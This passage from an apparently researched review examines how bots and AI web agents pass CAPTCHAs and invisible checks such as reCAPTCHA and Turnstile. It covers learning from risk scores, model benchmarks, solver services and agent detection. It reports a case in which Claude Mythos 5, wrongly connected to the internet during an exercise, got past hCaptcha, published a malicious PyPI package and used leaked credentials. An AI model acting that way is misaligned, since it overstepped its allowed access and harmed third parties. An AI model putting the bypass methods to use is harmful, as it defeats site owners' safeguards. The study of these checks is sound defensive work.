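Experimenting also carried little penalty. The team gave wrong answers every hour for a week using the same cookie, and that cookie still got an immediate pass once the browser details looked normal again. At the best rate they found, they got more than 52,000 immediate passes a day from a single network address.

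The researchers also learned part of the picture test's grading rule from its verdicts. They submitted deliberately imperfect answers and found that reCAPTCHA usually accepted answers with one mistake. On 700 collected challenges, their best picture-recognition set-up would have passed about 61% with this tolerance and 40% without it. Against the live service, the full program passed 70.8% of 2,235 picture challenges, helped by pictures that Google had reused.

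After the researchers reported their findings, Google changed the risk analysis and stopped accepting answers with mistakes. It therefore had the chance to fix the flaw behind the cookie result. The leak that exposed the flaw is harder to remove, because a service that lets trusted visitors skip a puzzle can't hide from them that they skipped it.

### Learning to move a pointer

A few months after Google launched reCAPTCHA v3, Akrout, Feriani and Akrout asked in *Hacking Google reCAPTCHA v3 using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) whether a program could learn to move a pointer to earn a high score. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually favours the actions that bring higher rewards. A risk score is already a number, so it can serve directly as the reward.

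The researchers simplified the web page to a grid, where the pointer could move up, down, left or right, one step at a time, until it reached a button. On a grid of 100 by 100 positions, the trained program scored 0.9 in 97.4% of 1,000 runs. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, which they handled as a series of smaller grids, it did so in 96.7% of runs. When the pointer moved in larger jumps, reCAPTCHA treated the program as a bot in more than 20% of runs.

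The same paper also reports low scores when the browser showed signs of automation or the connection came through Tor, a network that hides a user's address, and higher scores when the browser was signed in to a Google account. The researchers dealt with the automation and network problems before the main test, so the 97.4% covers only pointer movement, which is one part of the system.

The paper also gives no score for an untrained program in the same browser, so we can't tell how much of the success came from learning. It doesn't report how many scores the program needed, either. Searles and colleagues say the attack needed only 2,000 training data points, but that is the paper's figure for one batch, and the paper doesn't give the number of batches.

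### Months of practice on live sites

Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and colleagues (2022) made the missing comparison in *Captcha me if you can*. They also used the reCAPTCHA v3 score as the reward, but on working websites and, as Ousat and colleagues note, over months of real interaction. Their most capable program controlled typing and scrolling as well as the pointer.

Stanislowski, in *Assessing Flaws in CAPTCHA Security through Progress in AI*, a student review from 2025, describes the three sites they used. The researchers ran one themselves. The second received hundreds of requests a day and gave them access to its scores. The third received thousands a day and gave them no scores, so they could see only whether it blocked the program. They used the third site purely as a test, and separated sessions that reCAPTCHA trusted from the start from those it did not:

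| Start of session | Program that did not learn | Program that had learned |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 84.3% got through | 99.6% got through |
| Not trusted | 20.8% got through | 70.1% got through |

The widely cited 99.6% comes from the trusted sessions, where an untrained program already got through five times out of six. Training made a bigger difference in the untrusted sessions, adding 49 percentage points. That made up for much of the disadvantage of an untrusted session, but the trained program there still did worse than the untrained one in a trusted session.

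On the second site, the program's average score rose modestly as it learned, from about 0.45 to 0.65. An earlier version that could no longer adapt scored well at first but then declined, which Stanislowski thinks was probably because reCAPTCHA detected its repetitive behaviour. Frequent requests also lowered the score, so the researchers couldn't speed up the learning just by making more attempts.

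The third site is the most informative because the program had learned elsewhere and still got through without seeing a score. But it is only one site, and getting through depended on its threshold as well as on the score. A stricter threshold would have blocked more attempts.

### Scores compared with pass or fail

A pass or fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, while a score with four levels carries up to two bits and one with eleven levels up to about 3.5. These maximums understate the score's advantage for a program that is doing badly. If a site admits visitors who score 0.5 or more, a program that improves from 0.1 to 0.3 fails both times, but its score shows the improvement.

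A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose scores vary from visit to visit along a bell curve, and a change in behaviour shifts the whole curve upwards. The table gives the number of attempts needed with the old behaviour, and again with the new, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level:

| Improvement in pass rate | Attempts if the program sees pass or fail | Attempts if it sees the score |
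|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | about 290 | about 160 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 | about 210 |

Hiding the score only about doubles the work for a program that already passes fairly often, but multiplies it by eleven for one that almost never passes. Real scores are rounded to a few levels, which would narrow the gap somewhat.

Pass-or-fail feedback slows learning but doesn't stop it. Cloudflare's Turnstile gives websites only a pass or a fail, yet Stanislowski reports that Maxime Sateur and colleagues showed in 2025 that a similar learning attack worked against it. The problem extends beyond CAPTCHAs. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues write in *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) that AI systems in real use remain vulnerable to attacks that rely only on the system's decisions, but that defences can also adapt through the same interaction.

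A service can also add random noise to its scores. Stanislowski thinks reCAPTCHA v3 probably does, because published code from v2 pointed to it. A learner can average the noise away, but halving its effect takes four times as many attempts. The noise also shifts people's scores, so some people close to the threshold will fail because of it.

### Verdicts that arrive late

A site can also let the visitor carry on and impose a restriction later, for example by hiding an account's posts a few days after it opened. No published experiment compares this directly with an immediate score or a pass-or-fail verdict, but a delayed restriction should be much harder to learn from. If an account has done fifty things before the restriction appears, any of them could have caused it. The program may also fail to detect the restriction, and an account with no restrictions today may still be restricted later.

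Waiting for verdicts also slows learning. A program that gets one every three days gets about 120 a year, too few for either row of the table above. An attacker with thousands of accounts can wait for all their verdicts at once, so the delay hurts a small operator far more than a large one. Some restrictions are also easy to spot. For example, anyone can check whether a comment has appeared on a public page.

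The site has to accept whatever the program does in the meantime, and a ticket sale is harder to undo than a spam comment. Silent restrictions keep a bot from learning, but they also harm people who trigger them by mistake. Those people don't know that anything is wrong and have no reason to complain, so the site doesn't hear about its errors.

### Who sees the score

Because only the website's server receives a reCAPTCHA v3 score, an attacker can't read it while visiting somebody else's site.

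The protection has two gaps. One is that the site's response can reveal which side of a threshold a visitor's score fell on. According to *Robot Visions* (2026), v2 and v3 share a risk analysis system, and a site can show a puzzle when v3 isn't confident enough about a visitor. A visitor who gets the puzzle learns that their score fell on the wrong side of the threshold, which is roughly what Sivakorn and colleagues learned from v2. The site can move the threshold, but visitors can still find out which side they are on as long as the site treats the two sides differently.

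The other gap is that anyone who runs a website with reCAPTCHA v3 can see its visitors' scores. Hiding scores on other sites therefore helps only if what a program learns from one site's scores works poorly on another. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues showed that it can work well enough, using their program on a site that did not share its scores. Scores are still unlikely to match perfectly between sites, because reCAPTCHA gathers data on how people normally use each one. Ousat and colleagues also warn that scores can drift over time and differ from one site to another.

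Hiding the score from websites as well would close the second gap. But a site that gets only a pass or a fail can't set its own threshold, so a bank would have to accept the same one as a newspaper's comment section.

### Whether the results still apply

The details of the older studies are out of date. In 2016, pointer movement had no effect on the early reCAPTCHA v2. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) tested the later version and found that its program faced fewer puzzles when the pointer moved. Google had evidently changed the rule, so anything a program had learned about the old one would have been incomplete at best.

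After the 2022 study, Google instead closed the researchers' report as "intended behavior/won't fix", according to Stanislowski, who suggests that the company was relying on reCAPTCHA to adapt by itself. Google probably trains reCAPTCHA on the bot traffic it sees, though the company doesn't publish how. Cloudflare is more open. *Announcing Turnstile, a user-friendly, privacy-preserving alternative to CAPTCHA* says that the company swaps its background tests in and out as their effectiveness changes, and adjusts them to each visitor.

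When a service retrains, what a program learned earlier becomes less useful, but the program can retrain too. In *Adversarial Agents*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on machine-learning models in general and found that a program that kept its experience from earlier attacks carried out later ones more effectively and with less effort. Whether this is enough against a live service depends on which side adapts faster. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues needed months, which suggests that a service would be much harder to attack if it made large changes to its rule every few weeks.

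The move to Fraud Defense kept the same verification steps, but tests that Ousat and colleagues ran in 2026 raise serious doubt about the older results. Browser and account history dominated the v3 score, and every browser set-up without an established history scored 0.1 with all four agents. A program that experimented with its pointer movements without such a history might get 0.1 every time, and would then have no way to learn from the score which movements worked better.

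## How well AI agents solve CAPTCHA puzzles

A program needs to learn from verdicts only if it can't already pass the test. Golle's program had to study thousands of labelled photographs before it could sort cats from dogs, but a general AI model can name either animal in a picture it has never seen. Several research groups have given such models CAPTCHA puzzles without training them on the answers. The models' scores show how well an AI web agent can solve the puzzles without help from leakage.

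### Scores on ordinary puzzles

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) built 225 puzzles of 20 kinds for *Open CaptchaWorld*, such as clicking icons in a given order or dragging a piece into place. They left out distorted text and simple picture recognition because ordinary programs already solve those. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%, and no other agent solved more than 25%. Each agent tried one puzzle of each kind, so o3's score probably means it solved eight out of 20, and luck on two puzzles could have moved the score by ten points.

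Some of these puzzles stopped blocking AI agents within a year. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* reports that by February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 always passed puzzles that ask for a particular animal, and passed 80% to 90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the visitor swaps two cells of a grid to complete a row.

In September 2026, *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced 4,000 new test puzzles of the same 20 kinds. Two people solved 94.1% of them. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 49.4% and 69.2% with the same screen and controls. The gap between people and the best general model had shrunk from 53 percentage points to 25 in about 16 months. The trend is rough because the puzzles and the agents' controls differed between the two studies. It also probably understates the progress, since OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger models by then.

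Both studies used puzzles that researchers made. *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, by the company Roundtable, tested agents on Google's real reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that the challenges timed out. If attempts are independent, an agent that passes 60% of the time has an 84% chance of passing at least once in two tries.

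### The HLL benchmark

The most detailed measurements come from *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification") by Song, Su and colleagues (2026). They tested eight models on ten families of puzzles in June 2026. The agent saw a page, clicked, typed or dragged, then saw the result, and repeated this until it submitted an answer or ran out of steps or time.

In the basic version, only the final answer counted. The researchers made the task harder in three ways. They put the puzzle in a realistic web page, sometimes with decoy buttons. For five families, they made the puzzle itself harder, for example by requiring a more exact position. For eight families, they also checked the recorded clicks and drags, and rejected a correct answer if the record didn't fit a genuine solution. For instance, a dragged piece had to move without sudden jumps, and each change to a board had to be a legal move.

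| Model | Ten families, plain page | Ten families, cluttered page | Eight families, answer only | Same eight, actions checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 11.9% | 2.5% |
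| GLM-5V | 16.2% | 16.2% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 2.5% |

Clutter made a modest difference to the leading models' scores, but harder puzzles lowered them sharply. On the five puzzle families with a hard version, average scores fell from 97.8% to 62.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 79.2% to 37.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.7% to 24.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Checking the actions had the largest effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which dropped from first place to third. It put the slider in the right position 98% of the time but passed only 10% of the time when the movement also counted. Song and colleagues conclude that producing a believable series of actions is a separate ability from finding the answer.

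A site chooses which puzzle to show, and an attacker chooses which model to use. The next table therefore gives the best score that any of the eight models achieved on each family:

| Puzzle | Best score, answer only | Best score, actions checked |
|---|---|---|
| Type distorted text | 100% | not tested |
| Solve a logic or arithmetic problem | 96.3% | not tested |
| Select pictures in a category | 98.0% | 51.5% |
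| Choose the missing patch of a picture | 98.3% | 50.3% |
| Move a slider to fill a gap | 98.3% | 48.3% |
| Drag a jigsaw piece into place | 97.8% | 29.8% |
| Click objects in a photograph in order | 96.5% | 50.5% |
| Swap tiles to restore a picture | 96.5% | 50.3% |
| Make five in a row on a board | 88.0% | 90.3% |
| Click icons in order | 55.5% | 20.3% |

When the test checks only the answer, an attacker who picks the right model passes nine of the ten families at least 88% of the time. Even when the test also checks the actions, the best model passes the hardest family in about one of every five attempts. That rate is far too high for a site that allows unlimited retries, but the family could still be useful to a site that limits them.

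### How much the drop proves

Song and colleagues report no scores for people on either set of rules. This matters most for the checks on actions, because a person who uses a trackpad or picks the same wrong patch several times might fail them too. If people passed 95% of the time, the checks would separate them well from Gemini, which passed 45% of the time. At 60%, the gap would be much smaller, and a site would turn away four in ten human visitors.

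The individual figures are also noisy. GPT-5.4 restored 36.5% of tile pictures when only the answer counted and 50.3% when its actions had to pass as well. A stricter rule can't raise the score on the same attempts, so the two figures must come from different attempts, and chance or easier puzzles must explain the rise. Differences of ten points between models may therefore mean little, but Claude's drop of 64 points is too large for chance or easier puzzles to explain.

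It is harder to tell whether the model or its software caused the drop. An agent's model chooses where a piece should go, and other software turns that choice into mouse movements. If the software moves the pointer in one jump, the agent will fail the check even if the model chose the right place. Song and colleagues list jumps and missing actions among the reasons for failure, but don't work out how much each contributed. A developer could change the software at any time, but fixing a weakness in the model might take a new generation of models.

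One condition favoured the agents. Each attempt could last up to 20 minutes, and real services often give visitors much less time.

The published results stop at models from early 2026. HLL has no scores for three newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best evidence about these models is GPT-6's success in the parody CAPTCHA game. The circle-drawing and parking levels require continuous control of the pointer, so GPT-6 can evidently do more than click. But the game lets players keep trying, so it doesn't show how often GPT-6 would pass on its first attempt.

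### Seeing the answer and missing the target

AI agents are very good at reading distorted text and recognizing what pictures show, the abilities that the first two generations of CAPTCHA tested. Four of the eight models in HLL typed the distorted text correctly every time, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each picked out pictures in a category with 98% accuracy.

Models are less reliable at pointing. Two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences showed models a screen of coloured rings and asked them to click the one with a gap. The models mostly missed, even though their explanations were right. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one model correctly described the target as a cyan ring in the lower central area. In another test, Grok recognised the insects in a grid of nine pictures but gave the wrong numbers for their squares,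 and once chose square ten, which did not exist.

Such errors compound when a puzzle requires several clicks in order. An agent that hits each icon 86% of the time would complete a four-icon sequence about 55% of the time, which is roughly Claude Opus 4.6's score on HLL's icon puzzles. At 97% accuracy per icon, it would complete 89% of sequences. A moderate improvement in pointing could therefore make a puzzle that looks fairly secure almost useless.

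Dragging puzzles pose a different problem, because agents sometimes don't realise that they need to drag anything. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* describes an agent that scrolled around a jigsaw puzzle and pressed "Submit" on its sixth step without moving a piece. Zhang and colleagues found that a small open model with no special training scored 56.6% on puzzles that submit themselves but at most 0.5% on those with a submit button, mainly because it rarely pressed the button. Neither failure shows much about whether the model could see the answer.

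More reasoning helps with some of these problems but creates others. Grok almost always failed the insect grid until the researchers switched on its reasoning mode, and then it succeeded nearly every time. But on a picture-rotation puzzle, Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and got seven out of ten right. When the researchers gave it the answers from a conventional program that had solved all ten, Gemini changed some of them and lost a fifth of its score.

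That program took 0.006 seconds per puzzle. A scripted bot can therefore easily solve a puzzle that is difficult for an expensive AI agent. A site that replaces its old CAPTCHA to keep out agents still has to keep out the bots.

### Puzzles designed around the gap

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* is an attempt to build tests from tasks that agents still do badly. The researchers tried many kinds of puzzle and kept only those where people passed more than 90% of a sample and Gemini 3 Flash passed less than 30%. This left 27 kinds, including counting holes in shapes, matching shadows to a light source and following an object that passes behind another.

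The best agent, running GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 5.9% of the puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash passed 3.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 3.0%. Participants with a computing background passed 98.8%, in an average of 31 seconds. Eight participants without that background passed 85.2%.

Agents scored much lower here than in any of the other tests, partly because of how the puzzles were selected. The researchers kept only puzzles that models of early 2026 failed. The scores show that such puzzles exist and that people can solve most of them, but not that the underlying skills are especially hard for machines to learn.

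An experiment with hints helps show whether an agent fails a puzzle because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't understand the task. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash hints on how to approach each kind of puzzle, written by another model that had read the test's code. In one kind, the visitor has to click red dots as they appear. Gemini's pass rate on it rose from 15% to 100%, so it could already click the dots but hadn't understood the task. This improvement accounts for nearly all of the rise in its overall score, from 3.2% to 6.4%. On most of the other 26 kinds, the hints made little or no difference.

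Ten of the 27 kinds of puzzle use animation. In several of them, a shape is visible only while the dots that form it are moving, and a still image looks like random noise. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 failed every animated puzzle. Both received the page as a series of screenshots, which may not have contained the information a person uses to solve the motion puzzles.

*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) bases a test on this effect, using 600 looping videos with six possible answers each. The 30 people who tried it averaged at least 99.6% correct. A random guess would pass a single challenge one time in six, which is too often. Requiring three rounds would cut that to about 0.5%, and people would still pass almost 99% of the time. The test depends heavily on how agents currently view a screen, and an agent that could watch continuous video would at least see what people see.

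*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* also argues that its puzzles make attacks prohibitively expensive. GPT-5.2 cost about $3,122 for 135 puzzles and passed eight, or roughly $390 per pass. But by the paper's own figures, Gemini 3 Flash cost $6.50 for 519 puzzles, or only about 39 cents per pass. That is still hundreds of times what Motoyama and colleagues found human solver services charging in 2010, so anyone who wanted many passes would have good reason to pay people instead.

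### Claude Mythos 5 at a sign-up page

In 2026 the AI model Claude Mythos 5 encountered a real CAPTCHA during a real but unintended break-in. It was taking part in a security exercise against a fictional company and had been told it had no internet access. According to Anthropic, which makes the model, a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The model planned to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and needed an account to do so.

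Press coverage focused on the model's trouble with the CAPTCHA. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, wrote that the bot was "indeed stumped". Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA*, reported that the struggle filled hundreds of pages of a 1,022-page transcript. The model read a distorted-text challenge correctly, then got stuck on hCaptcha's picture puzzles, according to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026). It deliberated for so long that its attempts kept expiring. In the account of this episode that Schneier relayed, the model also failed at one point to notice that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window.

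The CAPTCHA delayed Mythos 5 but didn't stop it. According to Anthropic's report, the model spent most of the session trying to upload the package. It settled on the plan by about its 70th action and published the package around its 1,400th, out of 1,881. The runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so the delay was probably several hours. The CAPTCHA caused only part of that delay, because the model also spent hundreds of actions looking for an email address and a phone number.

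PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into the company's database.

A delay of several hours would ruin the business of a spammer who needs thousands of accounts, but it makes little difference to an attacker who needs only one and can leave an agent running overnight. The case therefore supports Motoyama and colleagues' view of CAPTCHAs as a cost, and the CAPTCHA clearly failed to keep programs out.

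### hCaptcha's claim

In February 2026, hCaptcha said its puzzles still work against AI agents. A United Nations University article mentions the statement but describes CAPTCHAs as "increasingly unable to stop bots".

The PyPI case is the most direct independent evidence. One of the most capable models of its time failed hCaptcha's puzzles repeatedly before it passed. This fits hCaptcha's claim if the company means that agents fail most of their attempts, but contradicts it if the company means that the puzzles keep agents out. One run is not enough to estimate a pass rate, and the model's slow reasoning may have hurt it more than the pictures did.

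Other evidence supports the claim less strongly. The 2021 attack on hCaptcha succeeded with a much simpler program, although hCaptcha has since changed its puzzles. Teoh, Lin and colleagues point out in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* that companies could once easily defeat a solving program by switching to a new type of puzzle, because each program was trained for one type. General AI models threaten that defence because they don't need separate training for each type.

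The benchmark scores above don't settle whether agents can pass hCaptcha, since HLL, *CaptchaArena* and *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* all use their own puzzles. hCaptcha also relies on background clues about the visitor, according to Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?*, so it could block an agent that solves every picture. An independent test would have to run current agents on hCaptcha's live service, report how often they passed within the time limit, and give the same challenges to people.

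### How long the gap may last

On the 20 kinds of puzzle in *Open CaptchaWorld*, the best agent score rose about 29 points in 16 months. If that pace continued, agents would match people on these puzzles around the end of 2027. This forecast is weak because it rests on only two measurements, and agents may well match people sooner because the models in the second measurement were already out of date. Training specifically on such puzzles speeds up progress further, and raised the score of Zhang and colleagues' small open model from 11.4% to about 71%.

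Pointing and dragging are a poor basis for a lasting test, because companies have strong reasons to improve these skills in AI agents anyway. An agent that fills in forms or edits a spreadsheet has to click the right spot, notice what changed and know when to submit. Zhang and colleagues observe that CAPTCHAs require the same basic cycle. Progress on ordinary office work should therefore carry over to the puzzles, even if no developer sets out to beat them.

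Speed may separate people from agents for a while longer. A time limit already defeated GPT-5 on reCAPTCHA and held up Mythos 5 on PyPI. But people's speeds also vary widely. One kind of puzzle in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* involves matching views of a 3D frame, and even participants with a computing background took two minutes on average to solve it. A one-minute limit would have rejected many of them.

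Designers can also keep looking for new tasks that agents do badly, but this gets harder as agents improve, because each new puzzle must still be easy for nearly everyone. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, one participant without a computing background, aged between 80 and 90, passed only 66.7% of the puzzles, slightly below the best general model's score on the ordinary puzzles in *CaptchaArena*. If a site changed its puzzles every few months to stay ahead of agents, a visitor like this would also have to learn a new task each time.

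## What invisible checks recognise: the browser and the account

A script in a web page cannot directly observe whether a person is at the keyboard, so an invisible check has to rely on signs that usually accompany a person. One is behaviour, such as how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer. Another is technical authenticity, meaning that the browser is an ordinary one and no program seems to be controlling it. A third is history, meaning how long the browser, or an account signed in to it, has been in normal use.

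These proxies can conflict on the same visit. Someone with a new laptop and no Google account behaves like a person but has no history. An AI web agent using its owner's everyday browser has years of history but may click like a machine. Which visitor passes depends on how much weight the service gives each proxy.

### How agents type and click

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared seven AI web agents with 56 students. All of them booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a website that recorded their actions. The students moved the pointer across the screen, while the agents' pointers jumped to the next thing to click. Some agents pasted their text in one go, and others typed with gaps of 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys. ChatGPT Agent's browser sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac, yet the agent pasted with the Windows shortcut.

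The researchers trained a program to identify each visitor as a person or as one of the seven agents. They graded it with an F1 score, which falls below its maximum of 1 when the program misses visitors of one kind or mislabels others as that kind. The program scored 0.82 using only browser details and more than 0.999 using only behaviour.

Behaviour alone was a much less reliable signal on an unfamiliar task. When the program trained on two of the tasks and judged the third, its score dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80. With browser details added, the score stayed above 0.93.

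Behaviour also takes time to observe. The program needed about three minutes of activity to reach its best score from behaviour alone, or about one minute when it also had browser details. A login can take much less time. In one comparison by Ousat and colleagues, two agents finished in about 11 seconds.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) studied where the differences in behaviour come from, using 1,025 recorded sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three detectors that could answer only "human" or "bot" classified 30% to 39% of the agent sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a possible answer, their detectors recognised every agent session, even when the pointer retraced movements recorded from real people.

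The researchers attribute this to the automation software that carries out the model's decisions, not to the model's reasoning. The software doesn't produce the stream of small signals a physical mouse sends. A developer might therefore remove the difference by changing the software, without waiting for a better model.

The perfect result probably overstates how well such a detector would do on a real site. The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms, searched Google and read Wikipedia. The detectors may have learned differences between those tasks as well as differences between people and agents.

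### Signs of an automated browser

A browser controlled by a program normally sets a flag that any web page can read. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) found that 34% of the popular sites they scanned checked for it. They visited 10,000 sites with four automated browsers. Of these sites, 15.2% blocked Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, in "headless" mode, which shows no window. About 7% blocked each of the other browsers.

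Researchers use these harmless browsers to study privacy and security on the web. The blocks distort that research because whether a site blocks them depends on which company runs its infrastructure. About 37% of the sites on Cloudflare's network blocked at least one of the four browsers, compared with 5% of those on Google's.

A genuine browser is weaker evidence of a human user when an agent can work inside an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues recorded identical browser details for three different agents on the same Mac. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that lets Claude operate Chrome. The Claude-operated browser opened encrypted connections in the same ways as the researchers' own Chrome.

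Fayolle and colleagues combined many network and browser details and could still tell every agent they tested from a human visitor. But they made the human visits themselves, from two laptops, so the study doesn't show how many members of the public the method would mistake for agents.

Some developers offer modes that hide automation, but these often backfired. On Fayolle and colleagues' test sites, reCAPTCHA v3 admitted two agents in their normal mode but rejected both in their hiding mode. One agent's hiding mode changed browser details in ways that probably made them inconsistent with each other. The other's sent visits through network addresses with a bad reputation.

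### The same agents in four browsers

To find out which proxy matters most, Ousat and colleagues kept the agents the same and changed the browser. Each of four agents tried to log in to a test site from four set-ups, 20 times each. The set-ups were the automated browser that comes with the agent, a private window in ordinary Chrome, ordinary Chrome with a new profile, and ordinary Chrome with an established Google account. The table shows how many of the four agents each check admitted:

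| Check | Automated browser | Ordinary Chrome, no account | Chrome with established account |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| reCAPTCHA v2, invisible version | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Turnstile, invisible version | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Without the established account, reCAPTCHA v3 gave a score of 0.1 in all 240 attempts. With the account, each agent logged in at least 18 times out of 20, and the successful attempts scored between 0.7 and 1.0. The few failures occurred because the agent didn't finish the login.

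The agents had not become better at acting like people. In a separate comparison, two agents produced almost the same pattern of clicks and key presses. The one running as an extension in a browser with a history passed, while the one running in a clean automated browser scored between 0.1 and 0.3.

Changing the AI model made no difference to the score either. The researchers paired two agents with four models each and gave every pair 100 login attempts in the browser with the established account. The agents completed 710 of the 800 logins, and every completed login scored at least 0.9. The weakest pair completed only 55, because it had trouble with the form rather than with reCAPTCHA. A mediocre agent in a trusted browser therefore passes a check that a very capable agent fails in a new browser. None of these agents had to learn from earlier scores.

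An account also needs a history. Ousat and colleagues found that a newly created Google account was not enough, much as Sivakorn and colleagues had found ten years earlier.

In these tests, Turnstile's verdicts depended on the browser's authenticity and the agent's behaviour, while the account's history changed none of them. Two agents failed in their automated browsers but passed in ordinary Chrome, with or without an account. A third passed in every browser. The fourth failed in every browser, even with the established account, which the researchers attribute to its software's ability to click without moving the pointer.

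The study has no human comparison group, which is a serious gap for reCAPTCHA v3 because people also use private windows and new computers. If v3 also gave them 0.1, a site using the suggested threshold of 0.5 would reject them all. The researchers tested only desktop Chrome on their own test site, and they warn against attributing any single score to one cause.

### What solver services can pass on

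Ousat and colleagues also tested seven paid solver services, making 100 attempts with each service on every check it supported. Every service that supported reCAPTCHA v2 or Turnstile passed it every time. On reCAPTCHA v3, the services reached the 0.5 score threshold in 23% of attempts on average. The best service reached it in 63% of attempts, and three never reached it.

Only two of the seven services supported hCaptcha. Both always passed its easy setting. On the difficult setting, one passed 58% of the time and the other passed every time.

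The difference on reCAPTCHA v3 comes from the token that a solver service sends for its customer's program to submit to the website. A puzzle token shows that somebody solved the puzzle, no matter where, while a v3 token leads to a score for the browser that produced it. Ousat and colleagues think the services do badly on v3 because they don't reproduce the browser environment and behaviour that the score reflects.

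Removing the puzzle is not enough to stop these services, since they always passed Turnstile, which usually has none. A trusted history seems to be harder to sell in bulk than a solved puzzle or an ordinary-looking browser.

Paying a service to pass these checks is not necessarily expensive. Prices in the study ranged from about $0.10 to $5 per thousand attempts, depending on the service and the check. Even at $5, a service that succeeds 63% of the time delivers a thousand passes for about $8, or less than a cent each. Delay may deter some buyers more than price, such as those trying to get concert tickets before they sell out. A pass for reCAPTCHA v2 took between 7 seconds and more than two minutes.

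### Benchmarks from a company that sells detection

In October 2026 the vendor Proof of Human published a benchmark that counted scripted automation and AI agents separately. hCaptcha and Turnstile caught 95% to 100% of the scripted automation but at most 16% of the agent runs. reCAPTCHA v3 caught 72% to 100% of the agent runs but missed every run from one disguised scripted browser. A site that tested hCaptcha or Turnstile only on scripts would wrongly conclude that it was catching almost all bots.

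The samples were small, and the vendor sells a competing product. A catch rate also doesn't count the people a check wrongly rejects, so a check that rejected every visitor would have a catch rate of 100%.

An earlier test, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, has the same weakness. Roundtable compared its own detection product, Proof of Human, with four others, using 150 bot sessions for each. The products caught between 33% and 87% of the sessions, and Proof of Human caught the most. The company acknowledges that it tested no human visitors.

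That benchmark gave each product one overall rate for an equal mix of simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents. A product that caught all the scripts and automation tools but no AI agents would have scored 67%, well within the published range.

hCaptcha's result is also hard to interpret. Roundtable counted a session as caught if a puzzle appeared, unless an AI agent went on to solve it. Many agents refused to try, so hCaptcha got credit for their refusals. Roundtable adds that most agents could easily solve the puzzles when they did try, and calls the result an upper bound.

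Roundtable's findings on reCAPTCHA have also changed. Its *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* stated that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect AI agents in real browsers, using OpenAI's Operator as its example. In the October benchmark, v3 caught most agent runs. Both findings could be correct if the browsers had different histories, or if Google changed the scoring in between.

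### Why the studies disagree

reCAPTCHA v3 was a bigger obstacle to agents than Turnstile in both Ousat and colleagues' experiments and the October benchmark. In the experiments, v3 gave every automated browser a score of 0.1, but in the benchmark it missed one particular automated browser every time.

Fayolle and colleagues' results are closer to the benchmark. In early 2026 they sent 12 tools, half of them AI web agents, to sites with different defences. reCAPTCHA v3 admitted three common automation tools that used no disguise. Turnstile stopped all three but admitted most of the AI agents.

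The network address may explain part of the disagreement. Fayolle and colleagues ran many of their tools from a university network. Cloudflare's free bot protection let through even the simplest download programs on that network, although they openly identified themselves as automated. The researchers attributed this to the good reputation of the university's addresses, which might also have raised the tools' reCAPTCHA scores.

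The websites also differed, and a new test site gives reCAPTCHA little normal traffic to compare a visit with. Google may also have changed the scoring between the studies. No study varied the network, the site and the browser's history one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed.

Any published catch rate is therefore a poor guide for a website owner, because the same product can stop agents on one site and admit them on another. The owner would have to test it on the site's own visitors, including people.

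### Trust that a program can borrow

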